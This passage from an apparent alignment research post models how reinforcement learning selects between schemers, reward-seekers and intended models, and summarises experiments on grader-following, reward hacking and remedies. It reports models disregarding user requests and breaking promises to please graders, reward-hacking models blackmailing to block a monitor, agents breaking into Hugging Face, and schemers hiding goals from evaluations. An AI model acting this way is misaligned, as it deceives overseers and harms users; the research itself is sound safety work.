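Small disadvantages may matter less in reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.01 and a single choice of motive for all tasks, the schemer's average reward would have to be 0.069 lower to cancel its 10-bit lead. With a pass-or-fail reward, that means about seven more failures per hundred tasks. Extra reasoning doesn't affect the reward unless it causes failures or incurs a length penalty.

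A reader of the post by Mallen and Shlegeris asked whether speed belongs in the prior, since slowness seems to matter only when it reduces reward. Mallen agreed that a length penalty selects by behaviour. But a transformer's depth also limits how many steps it can take in sequence, and training might favour short chains of computation for other reasons. Penalties that reduce reward therefore belong in the loss gap, and other influences that favour speed belong in the prior.

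Larger differences may also obscure ones this small. Carlsmith's examples are how early developers stop training and how much room they allow for written reasoning. In the running example, irrelevant differences between two models added up to about 100 nats over a million examples, ten times the loss that reasoning is assumed to add here. These differences cancel out if training can combine any motive with any set of skills. If skills and motives develop together, the outcome depends mostly on chance, and the schemer beats the reward-seeker about 49% of the time.

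A published estimate for near-future models is also fairly close to a tie. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, Woodruff and Mallen (2026) consider only models that want reward. They assign 55% to models that want it just for the current episode. The other 45% goes to models that want reward for other episodes too, with 25% for those that hide this in training to protect their goal and 20% for those that don't. They consider a model that wants reward beyond the episode essentially a schemer.

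They argue that such a model faces temptations that a schemer with a distant goal does not. Suppose developers use a separate episode to reward a model for confessing to tricks it used earlier. A model that wants to use a trick again may keep quiet and lose the reward, while one that wants to make paperclips has little reason to risk that reward during training. But a model that already thinks carefully about how developers score it may find it easier to hide its goal.

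Their odds of 55 to 25 for episode-only reward-seekers over the models that hide a wider goal correspond to 0.79 nats. At β = 1, a change of 0.79 nats in the loss gap, summed over all of training, would make the two equally likely.

### When training does not preserve the ratio

The Gibbs posterior leaves the probability ratio between equally rewarded motives unchanged, but ordinary gradient ascent does not. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) proves that when two strategies earn the same highest reward, whichever starts out more common pulls steadily further ahead, as long as the model sometimes uses a worse strategy. This happens because both strategies beat the average reward by the same amount, so the more common one receives the larger update. Barzdukas and colleagues had proved the same result earlier.

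Suppose a model at first fails in 97% of its responses, uses strategy A in 2% and strategy B in 1%, and both strategies always succeed. According to the equations, the ratio of A to B grows from 2:1 to 50:1 by the time the failure rate has fallen to 1%. If the model had started with the same ratio but a failure rate of only 10%, the ratio would have grown to about 4:1. A modest prior advantage can therefore become a large one when a model starts with a high failure rate.

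Chance can decide between hypotheses that are exactly tied. Geodesic ran simulations in which the two best strategies started out equally common, and random differences in the early samples led to very different mixtures, especially with small batches and large steps.

The same happens with motives that earn the same reward. In another simulation, Geodesic gave a model an aligned motive and a misaligned one that produced identical behaviour in training. Three runs started with different shares of the two and had indistinguishable training records. Only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations.

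In *Why2Speak* (2026), three language-model training runs used the same reward for accuracy and differed only in their random seeds. Their scores on a measure of one behavioural trait were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign varied. The scores differed more between runs than between this reward and another meant to promote faithfulness. With only three runs for each reward, this is weak evidence about how much other traits vary.

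Mallen and Shlegeris find strong path dependence somewhat plausible, and concede that their model would then be of little help. Their graph represents a typical episode, but explaining path dependence requires following a long chain of updates, each of which depends on the patterns already present. Even a strong early motive may not last, though. Elliott and colleagues point out that a policy late in training can use a fundamentally different algorithm from an early one.

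### Reflection after training

Even a correct posterior over a model's motives at the end of training may not describe its motives in use. One reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post objected that it left out reflection, in which a model reconsiders its own aims. The reader expected reflection to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. When another reader asked about models that keep learning after release, Mallen suggested choosing a time and including everything that affects a motive's influence up to then.

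Redwood Research gives two reasons why fitness-seeking might not survive reflection. Concepts such as "reward" may make little sense in many situations a powerful model encounters. And if a model wants immediate reward but also has even a weak long-term goal, the long-term goal gives it a reason to preserve and spread that goal, while the wish for immediate reward gives it no similar reason. But Redwood Research notes that short-term motives could shape later ones, for instance through a model's inhibitions against drifting from what its developers want.

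A new goal might need to arise in only one copy of a model. Redwood Research argues that the goal could then spread to other copies through shared memory or context, and cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself Mecha-Hitler online. Suppose a company runs a million copies, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of adopting an ambitious long-term goal. On average, ten copies would adopt one, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. Whether the goal spreads depends on how the copies communicate. So a model could start scheming later even if the probability of scheming at the end of training is negligible.

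### Selection by developers

Companies also test models and retrain those that fail, so the models they release are a selected subset of those they train. Mallen and Shlegeris describe this as a double bind for misaligned motives, because the behaviour that earns the most reward in training may fail an evaluation. For example, a pure reward-seeker would misbehave in a test that truthfully offered it reward for doing so, if it believed the offer.

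We can include an evaluation in the log-odds rule by adding the logarithm of the ratio of the pass rates. If 1% of reward-seekers and 90% of schemers pass, the evaluation adds ln 90, or 4.5 nats, to the schemer's log odds. With the earlier odds of 22 to 1 for a reward-seeker over a schemer, if the company trains new models independently until one passes, the released model is about four times as likely to be a schemer as a reward-seeker.

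If every intended model passes, the same evaluation adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the intended model's log odds over the reward-seeker. That is far less than the 30.7 nats by which the intended model trailed training-gaming in the running example. An evaluation that reward-seekers usually fail may therefore replace them with schemers more often than with intended models.

The pass rates could also be quite different. A schemer may not understand its situation well enough to hide, and a reward-seeker may pass because it does not believe the developers' offer. Redwood Research warns that if developers train against the evaluation instead of starting again, a reward-seeker might just learn to distrust such offers. Developers who keep finding misalignment have to choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind competitors.

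Evaluations that record only behaviour cannot distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour in every test. *From personas to intentions* argues that researchers also need evidence from inside the model and from experiments that intervene on it.

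## Testing the calculation against training experiments

Researchers can count how often a behaviour appears during training, although they can't directly observe a model's motives and compare them with a calculated posterior. The log-odds rule for reinforcement learning predicts how the behaviour's frequency should change. If responses with a trait earn more reward on average than responses without it, the trait's log odds should rise at a steady rate, and doubling the reward gap should double that rate. A trait that earns less reward should become less common, and the frequency of one that never appears in the samples should stay at zero.

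Steady growth in log odds produces uneven growth in percentages. For example, if 1% of responses have the trait and its reward lead is 0.1, then under the rule the share reaches 7% after 20 units of training time, 36% after 40, 80% after 60 and 97% after 80. Ordinary gradient ascent would take about 1,082 units just to reach 50%, so a test of the rule has to record how fast the share changes as well as whether it rises or falls.

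### The Price equation

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, by three researchers at Cambridge, says a trait "hitchhikes" in reinforcement learning if outputs that have it become more or less probable even though the reward does not target it. The paper compares this to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

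The researchers show that such changes follow the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. Give every output a score s for the trait, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The trait level is the average score, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each output. Let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies an output's probability, and let Δs be any change in the output's score. Averaging over the old outputs, the new trait level is the average of ω × (s + Δs), so

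change in trait level = average of ωs − average of s + average of (ω × Δs).

The new probabilities have to sum to 1, so the average of ω is 1. We can therefore multiply the second term by the average of ω without changing it, which turns the first two terms into the covariance of ω and s:

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs).

The covariance is called the selection term, and it is positive when the update favours outputs with high scores. The other term, called transmission, is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for a trait inside the network, because the updated model can produce the same text through different internal activity.

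Let p be the share of outputs with a given yes-or-no trait, and let ω₁ and ω₀ be the average factors for outputs with and without it. The selection term is then p × (1 − p) × (ω₁ − ω₀), and the log odds of the trait rise by exactly ln(ω₁/ω₀). If ω₁ is 10% higher than ω₀, the log odds rise by 0.095 nats whatever p is. The share rises by about 0.1 percentage points if it starts at 1%, and by 2.4 if it starts at 50%.

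The Price equation is an identity, so it would hold even if the updates were random. The log-odds rule adds a claim that could be false, that ln(ω₁/ω₀) equals the reward lead times a constant that stays the same from one update to the next. So when the Price equation matches the measured change in a trait, this confirms that the researchers took enough samples, but it doesn't confirm the log-odds rule. The Cambridge researchers say explicitly that their equation accounts for changes that have already happened. To forecast, they would need an extra assumption about how the model's outputs will change, and the log-odds rule is one candidate.

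### Hints that are often right

The direction of change is easier to test. One simulation used 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each answer's chance of earning a reward depended only on its hidden quality, and some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread if it was more common among good answers and declined if it was more common among bad ones. It could not spread if no answer had it.

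They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in control runs, each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the four options. The model had to reply with a single letter and earned a reward only if that letter was right. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. They repeated every condition with three random seeds.

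To measure how much the models relied on the hints, the researchers used 512 other questions and gave each question two different wrong hints. They recorded how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the hint pointed to it than when the hint pointed to another wrong answer. The next table shows the results alongside how much more reward a model would get by always following the hint than by guessing at random, which is right 25% of the time.

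| Share of training hints that were right | Reward lead over guessing | Response to wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | almost no effect |
| 25% | 0 | almost no effect |
| 50% | 0.25 | follows almost all of them |
| 75% | 0.50 | follows almost all of them |
| 90% | 0.65 | follows almost all of them |

The models learned to follow hints only where this lead was positive, as the rule predicts. But the lead depends on what a model would do without the hints, which may not be guessing. A model that could already solve 95% of the problems would lose reward by following hints that were right 90% of the time, so the rule predicts it would learn to ignore them. The result for hints that were right half the time makes sense if the model would have got fewer than half the answers right without them. That is plausible for a small model that couldn't write out its reasoning.

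When hints were right only 10% of the time, a model could have done slightly better than guessing by avoiding the suggested option. Choosing at random among the other three would have been right 30% of the time, a lead of 0.05 over guessing among all four. The near-zero effect shows no sign of this habit. The lead may have been too small to matter in 100 updates, the habit may have been too rare at the start, or a better strategy may have been available.

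The grader in this experiment made no mistakes, whereas in the running example training-gaming gains its 100 nats entirely from misgraded answers. The models still learned to follow wrong hints, because following hints was usually an easy way to get the right answer. The problem came from the mix of prompts and the limits of the model, so a company with a perfect grader could still have it, and auditing the grader would not reveal it.

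The final results provide little evidence about how quickly the models came to follow the hints. If guessing is the right comparison, the log odds of following the hint should rise 2.6 times as fast when hints are right 90% of the time as when they are right half the time. But all three groups of models ended near the maximum, where that difference is no longer visible.

### Features that stopped growing

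A second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B-Base and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Before training, the researchers measured how strongly each feature correlated with answering arithmetic word problems correctly. They selected the five features with the strongest positive correlation, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost none. They then trained the model on such problems for 20 updates, changing only the layers after the one where they measured the features. This kept each feature's score fixed for a given text and made the transmission term zero.

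The features with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative correlation less active, while the other five mostly stayed near their starting levels. The Price estimates predicted the change at each update with a correlation of 0.98.

However, all the features levelled off after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. A feature with a constant reward lead would not level off like this, so the lead most likely disappeared. The researchers measured the correlations only once, before training, and training changes them. For example, if a feature is typical of answers that abandon the problem halfway, it stops separating good responses from bad ones once training has made such answers rare, and the remaining gains come from other changes.

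The same could happen to a loss gap. In the running example, we multiplied a mean gap of 0.0001 nats by a million examples, treating the gap as constant throughout training. A company that measured the gap early in a run and extrapolated could overestimate the total several times over, or underestimate it if the model got better at gaming during training.

### Traits that start out rare

The behaviour in the hint experiment would occur fairly often by chance, since a random guess agrees with the hint a quarter of the time. Arguments about training-gaming usually concern much rarer behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied a planted behaviour that earned more reward than a model's own attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its frequency from at most 0.2% of cases to between 40% and 98%, a gain of at least 5.8 nats. But a behaviour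 at 0.2% already turns up about once in 500 responses, so its growth is weak evidence about a strategy that would turn up once in a billion.

*Select and Improve* gives some reason to expect selection to matter in reasoning tasks generally. In its experiments, choosing among strategies already present in the model's pretraining data sometimes improved performance more than getting better at any one of them. A calculation based on priors and reward leads should work best in such cases. Where improvement dominates, the lead keeps changing and the calculation needs constant updating.

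The selection term in the Price equation also doesn't explain why some outputs gain probability. Apollo Research, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines. They developed it partly because arguments about which traits will spread are still mostly qualitative, and measuring the pressures would give the people making those arguments common ground. The claim in *Physics of RL* that more varied training favours reward-seeking is one such argument, since it rests on a toy model. Testing it would require training similar models for equally long on different numbers of environments.

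### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Unlike following a hint, training-gaming often isn't visible in the output, because intended behaviour usually gets a high score from the grader too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for training-gaming by changing a model's beliefs about the grader.

The experiments used two copies of the same model, each trained on a different set of invented documents written to resemble ordinary training text. One set might describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other set would reverse the preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If the first copy wrote more list comprehensions than the second, the grader's supposed preference had more influence on the model than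 the users' did.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but Højmark and colleagues avoided it for two reasons. Many of the beliefs were implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of loop, and a model might not accept them just from reading them. A capable model might also recognise the prompt as a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted.

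They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is close to what we call training-gaming, and it covers both reward-seekers and schemers. The definition is slightly wider because a "grader" can also be a monitor that watches the model after deployment.

Højmark and colleagues mainly studied OpenAI's o3, using versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. On 14 coding evaluations, they looked at three style choices: list comprehensions, double quotation marks and defensive coding (adding checks for unexpected inputs). They measured the difference in log odds between the two copies, which is in the same units as the calculation. When the documents put the grader in conflict with another authority, the average difference rose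 over the run as the model increasingly sided with the grader. It changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities. The strength of the trend toward the grader varied between evaluations.

The rule predicts this direction if attending to the grader earns extra reward. The comparison between other authorities makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later versions absorbed the documents better. But the versions all come from a single run, so the trend can't show whether the length of the training or the variety of its tasks was responsible.

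The transcripts are consistent with this. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two of the o3 versions reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of cases and took an action aimed at the grader in about 40%. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the request. Højmark and colleagues chose that case for its clarity, so it doesn't show what is typical.

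The experiments also included gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests. The documents shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86 points. This bears on whether an imperfect reward teaches narrow exceptions or a general policy. A model that had learned only a few fixed tricks for passing tests would not be expected to change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed. In this case, training on cheating seems to have strengthened something broader than such tricks.

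### Breaking a promise

In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish its work only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership prefers finishing the task. For the late version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

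For the late version, 87% is 1.90 in log odds and 9% is −2.31, a difference of 4.2 nats. The early version's difference is 0.7 nats. Each percentage comes from about 300 trials, which gives a sampling range of roughly 3.7 to 4.7 nats for the late version and 0.4 to 1.1 for the early one, so sampling noise doesn't explain the increase.

The 4.2 nats measure how much one model's behaviour changes when its beliefs change, not the posterior log odds of a reward-seeker over an intended model. To get closer to a quantity that the calculation uses, we can suppose that the model does whatever the grader rewards in some share of cases, does whatever the leadership prefers in another share, and ignores both in the rest. The difference between the two percentages is then the difference between the first two shares. The leadership's share can't exceed the lower percentage, because in the condition that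 produced it, every response that follows the leadership breaks the promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds | Implied share of cases decided by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 | 16–40% |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 | 78–87% |

On this reading, the log odds of deciding by the grader rose by between 1.7 and 3.6 nats from the early version to the late one. If the rule is right, this increase equals grader-following's average reward lead multiplied by the training time between the two versions. We don't have a figure for the lead, so we can't calculate the training time, but a lead of 0.1 would imply 17 to 36 units and a lead of 0.01 would imply 170 to 360.

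The baseline complicates the interpretation because, before training on either set of documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing. The documents about finishing therefore barely changed its behaviour, and nearly all the difference came from the documents about honesty, which made it keep its word. One explanation is that the late version already believed that graders reward finished work. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below the baseline. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any document that discusses honesty makes a model somewhat more honest, whichever authority the document says cares about honesty.

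Each set of documents also changed what both the grader and the leadership supposedly wanted, so the increase from 0.7 to 4.2 nats could mean that the grader had gained influence, that the leadership had lost it, or both. Either change would worry an alignment researcher, but only an increase in the grader's influence counts as growth in training-gaming under the rule.

The test can also miss a model that games its grader. In some transcripts, a model recognised the conflict between graders and users as a test and sided with the users because it expected the real graders to reward that. Such a model would score as if it cared about users. For highly capable models, a small difference in log odds is therefore weaker evidence than a large one.

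### A replication that found no effect

In December 2026, a participant in an AI safety course tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear. The author considered this bad for the research but good for Olmo's alignment.

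Olmo's training may not reward attention to the grader. If honest work gets as much reward as grader-following on nearly every task, the lead is zero and the rule predicts no growth in grader-following. That would be a good outcome for Olmo and would support the calculation, but nobody has measured the lead in either model's training.

Or the run may have been too short. Suppose grader-following starts in 16% of cases, and a long run like o3's adds 3 nats to its log odds. A run with the same lead and a tenth of the training time would add 0.3 nats, raising the share to only about 20%. With 300 trials at each stage, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so such a study would usually miss the increase. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the increase would be even smaller for a model that rarely reasoned about graders at first.

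A problem with the documents could also hide an effect. Both copies will behave alike, however strongly the model tends to follow its grader, if the documents don't change its beliefs or if it doesn't connect the grader they describe with the task it is given. A researcher can partly check for this by asking the two copies what graders prefer. The researcher could also run the method on a version of Olmo deliberately trained to follow its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with other models whose targets they knew. If the method found no effect there either, the null result would be only weak evidence that the original Olmo doesn't follow its grader.

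Two days after the Olmo post, Meinke (2026), one of the researchers behind the o3 study, described current models as "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* mainly addresses a different confusion, between reward-seeking and reward hacking. A model hacks its reward if it earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. It seeks reward if it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. A well-known game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, although it had no concept of reward. A coding model that considered faking its test results, decided that the grader would notice, and did honest work instead would be seeking reward without hacking it.

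The distinction matters for the loss gap because researchers often use the rate of cheating as a sign of training-gaming. The careful coding model would never cheat and would have the same loss as the intended model, so training would not favor either. Meinke expects such a model to behave well under oversight and badly once it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool. Meinke gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so in Meinke's view the agents did it because they pursue high scores in general.

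The Olmo result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking. It does not refute Meinke, who was writing about the field as a whole. The o3 versions had no safety training either, so their numbers don't apply directly to the models that companies release.

### β, priors and schemers

None of these studies estimated β. The hint experiment comes closest to allowing an estimate, because the researchers largely controlled the reward lead by choosing how often the hints were right. Suppose, for illustration, that hints are right half the time and the share a model follows rises from 2% to 98% over the 100 updates. The log odds of following a hint would rise by 7.8 nats, and dividing by a reward lead of 0.25 gives a β of about 31 nats per unit of reward. The 100 updates would then have the same effect as a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1/31,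 or 0.032.

The other conditions would provide a check. With hints that are right 90% of the time, the same rise should take about 38 updates. If it took 80, or 10, no single β would describe even this small experiment, and using one for a run with thousands of tasks would make little sense. A researcher could make this comparison with a few short runs by recording the models' choices frequently.

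The prior is harder to measure, because developers can count how often a model produces a visible behaviour before training but can't count motives the same way. The early version of o3 seems to have based its decision on the grader in 16% to 40% of cases on one task, but it had already been through some reinforcement learning, and Højmark and colleagues stress that the tendency depends on context. In ordinary conversation, a model may rely on what usually satisfies users, and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. The rate on one task therefore doesn't give the prior weight of "reward-seeker" as a description of the whole model.

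The experiments are least informative about scheming because the definition Højmark and colleagues use covers both schemers and reward-seekers. The results could have been the same 87% and 9% if the late version of o3 were a schemer.

If an update turns a reward-seeker into a schemer without changing the probability of any output, every ω in the Price equation is 1, so the selection term is zero and the whole change is transmission. The log-odds rule has no term for transmission, since it models each hypothesis's share under a reward that acts only through outputs. The experiment on internal features excluded transmission by design, because the researchers froze the layers where they measured the features. Freezing those layers suits a study of selection, but it meant the experiment could not have detected a change of motive that left the text unchanged.

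The method of contrasting beliefs might work better with different documents. Højmark and colleagues note that it could be used to study other dispositions. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that its rewards decide whether developers will modify or deploy it, and another on documents saying that developers record the rewards but never act on them. A model that wants reward for its own sake should follow the grader in both cases. A schemer should lose interest in reward in the second case, because reward would no longer help it keep its goal or gain influence. The test would work only if the schemer believed the documents, and a schemer has more reason than any other model to suspect that they were written to detect it.

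## Changing the outcome through the reward, the prior or the amount of training

A developer who wants less training-gaming can change any of the three quantities in the log-odds rule. Repairing the reward shrinks the advantage that gaming earns. Earlier training on suitable documents may lower the prior probability of gaming. A shorter run or a stronger KL penalty lowers β, so the same advantage shifts the log-odds less.

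In the example with a KL penalty, gaming starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, earns 0.1 more reward than honest work, and ends at odds of 2.2 to 1 when the coefficient τ is 0.01. Halving the lead to 0.05 cuts the final odds to about 0.015, or one gaming response for every 67 honest ones. Doubling τ has the same effect, because the change in odds depends only on the lead divided by τ. To get the same result by changing the prior, the developer would have to make gaming 148 times rarer at the start.

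These changes have different effects as training gets longer. Suppose there is no penalty, each step adds 0.01 nats to the log odds of gaming, and gaming reaches even odds after 921 steps. Making gaming 1,000 times rarer at the start subtracts 6.9 nats, which delays even odds by about 690 steps but doesn't prevent them. Halving the lead doubles the number of steps needed to 1,842. With a penalty, the log odds level off. The table gives the log odds of gaming in nats, under the natural policy gradient with a step size of 0.1.

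| Steps | No change | 1,000 times rarer at the start | Lead halved | KL penalty with τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −4.2 | −11.1 | −6.7 | −6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | −6.1 | −4.2 | −4.9 |
| 2,000 | 10.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 | −4.3 |
| 4,000 | 30.8 | 23.9 | 10.8 | −4.2 |

Of the three remedies, the rarer start protects best in a run of 1,000 steps and worst in a run of 2,000.

The table may understate the benefit of making gaming rare at the start of training. It doesn't account for how slowly rare strategies grow under ordinary gradient ascent, or for the chance that the model never samples gaming at all. If gaming starts at 1 in 10 million responses, a run that samples a million responses has about a 90% chance of never producing it.

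Of these changes, only removing the lead altogether works at every β. To use the others, developers need an estimate of β, or at least of how long training will continue. Apollo Research similarly considers it crucial to identify which training pressure makes a misaligned trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

### Repairing the reward

In the example of a million graded answers, correcting 307 of the grader's 1,000 errors makes the two models equally probable at β = 1. Correcting all 1,000 leaves the intended model with its full 69.3-nat lead.

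Fixing only some of the wrong tests helps less if the model can use a different strategy for each task, because fixing half of them then only halves the number of tasks it games.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, compared training in an exploitable coding environment with training in a patched version. In the exploitable version, they gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and a prompt describing the available exploits, such as exiting the program before any test ran. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time after 24 steps of reinforcement learning. It also behaved worse in settings unrelated to coding, an effect called emergent misalignment. In one evaluation scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague.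 Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and models trained in the patched environment also had lower misalignment scores than the cheating ones.

Jose and Stastny measured misalignment at the end of each run, so their results don't show whether the benefit of a patched environment would last through further training. In the log-odds rule, a patch affects only the tasks it covers, so gaming regains an advantage if a later stage of training contains new exploits.

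### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to change the prior directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions and act well. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action.

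On questions about scenarios like those in the documents, this model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. The rate was also lower on scenarios that the documents did not cover, at 6% instead of 40%. Filtering out most existing text about AI helped less, giving rates of 31% on the covered scenarios and 22% on the others.

The fall from 45% to 9% is a change of 2.1 nats in log-odds. Most of this difference remained after identical fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were then 34% and 9%, a difference of 1.7 nats. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. If these answers measured the starting odds of gaming, which nobody has shown, a change of 2.1 nats would delay gaming by about 210 steps in the example above.

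Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and they found that the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs raised the misaligned rate to 51% at first, but after fine-tuning that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This reversal is hard to describe as adding a constant to the log odds. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

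Documents describing intended behaviour should matter most when the later training data fit several motives equally well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied midtraining, a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, they found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on different descriptions of intended behaviour.

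Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much contrary evidence it takes to undo this. Their models chose ships for trading runs, and could either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. The researchers midtrained one model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

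This roughly matches the log-odds rule, under which only the conflicting examples should shift the odds. Here, 164 of them moved the log odds by 4.1 nats, or 0.025 nats each. Fine-tuning could also override midtraining in models of other sizes and with other amounts of midtraining, up to a billion tokens.

In conversation, the model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter about as often as the model that had not, so a developer who checked the prior by asking the model about its values would have missed the change.

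Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a different model, the charter documents made a difference of 34% after ordinary fine-tuning but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Under the rule, the effect shouldn't shrink if the two motives earn equal reward, but they may not have done so. Finding the cheapest ship may be easier than applying seven clauses, so a model that tried to follow the charter would have made more mistakes. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway.

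OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also tests such documents. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the benefits often disappeared after further training and did not extend to more realistic evaluations. So the effect of a better prior can last through some later training, but a small amount of contrary reward may cancel it.

### Shorter runs and stronger penalties

Lowering β holds back every behaviour that training would otherwise strengthen, including useful ones. Suppose a good debugging technique also starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 and earns 0.1 more reward than the model's usual approach. Raising τ from 0.01 to 0.02 keeps the technique at about 1.5% of responses, the same as gaming. With a lead of 0.3, it would still reach odds of about 330 to 1. The penalty therefore does least harm when useful skills earn much more reward than exploits do. If an exploit earns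 more than the skills, no value of τ will make the skills more common than an exploit that started out equally rare.

Later training can undo the benefit of stopping early or using a KL penalty. A run that stops at 500 steps leaves the log odds of gaming at −4.2 nats, and a later run with the same reward continues from there. With a KL penalty, this happens if the company starts a second run from the trained model and measures divergence from that model instead of the original. With τ = 0.02, each run adds 5 nats to the log odds, so two runs bring the odds of gaming to 2.2 to 1, the same as one run with τ = 0.01.

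Early stopping also has to happen before the exploit takes over. Jose and Stastny used GRPO, which stops changing the model once nearly every response cheats successfully, because the responses then earn equal rewards. In one set of their runs, cheating took over after 10 to 15 steps and misalignment then stayed flat, so stopping at step 20 instead of 24 would have made almost no difference.

### Permission to use the exploit

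With inoculation prompting, developers leave the exploit and its reward in place but tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed. Jose and Stastny, replicating an earlier experiment by Anthropic researchers, told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to cheat on nearly every problem, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

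The log-odds rule offers an explanation. The intended model loses reward when it refuses to cheat without permission. Permission doesn't change how answers are rewarded, but it lets the intended model cheat while still doing what its developers want, so it earns as much as a reward-seeker. In the example of a million graded answers, an effective instruction would reduce the 100-nat loss gap to zero and leave the intended model with its 69.3-nat lead.

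This removes the pressure towards training-gaming without adding any pressure against it. If the prior already favours a reward-seeker, it remains the more likely outcome when rewards are equal. The explanation also assumes that the model believes the instruction and treats it as limited to the training context. A model could instead learn to cheat whenever someone seems to care only about passing tests, as some users will.

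Results for inoculation prompting differ between experiments. Jose and Stastny report that a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. They also note that the instruction can speed up cheating, because the model tries exploits more often.

Another limitation is that developers have to control the prompts. Jose and Stastny therefore tested whether a model could be taught the permission beforehand, so that prompts in later training would not need to state it. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model's answers then expressed this view and argued for it when challenged. In later training, the model learned to cheat faster than before and became more misaligned. The cheating models scored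 between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

So the documents changed the model's stated opinion but did not protect it as the same idea had in a prompt. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and being a bad AI. To check this, they wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. After learning to cheat, a model trained on those documents gave markedly more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. At this scale, documents could create a new association but not undo one the model had learned from far more text.

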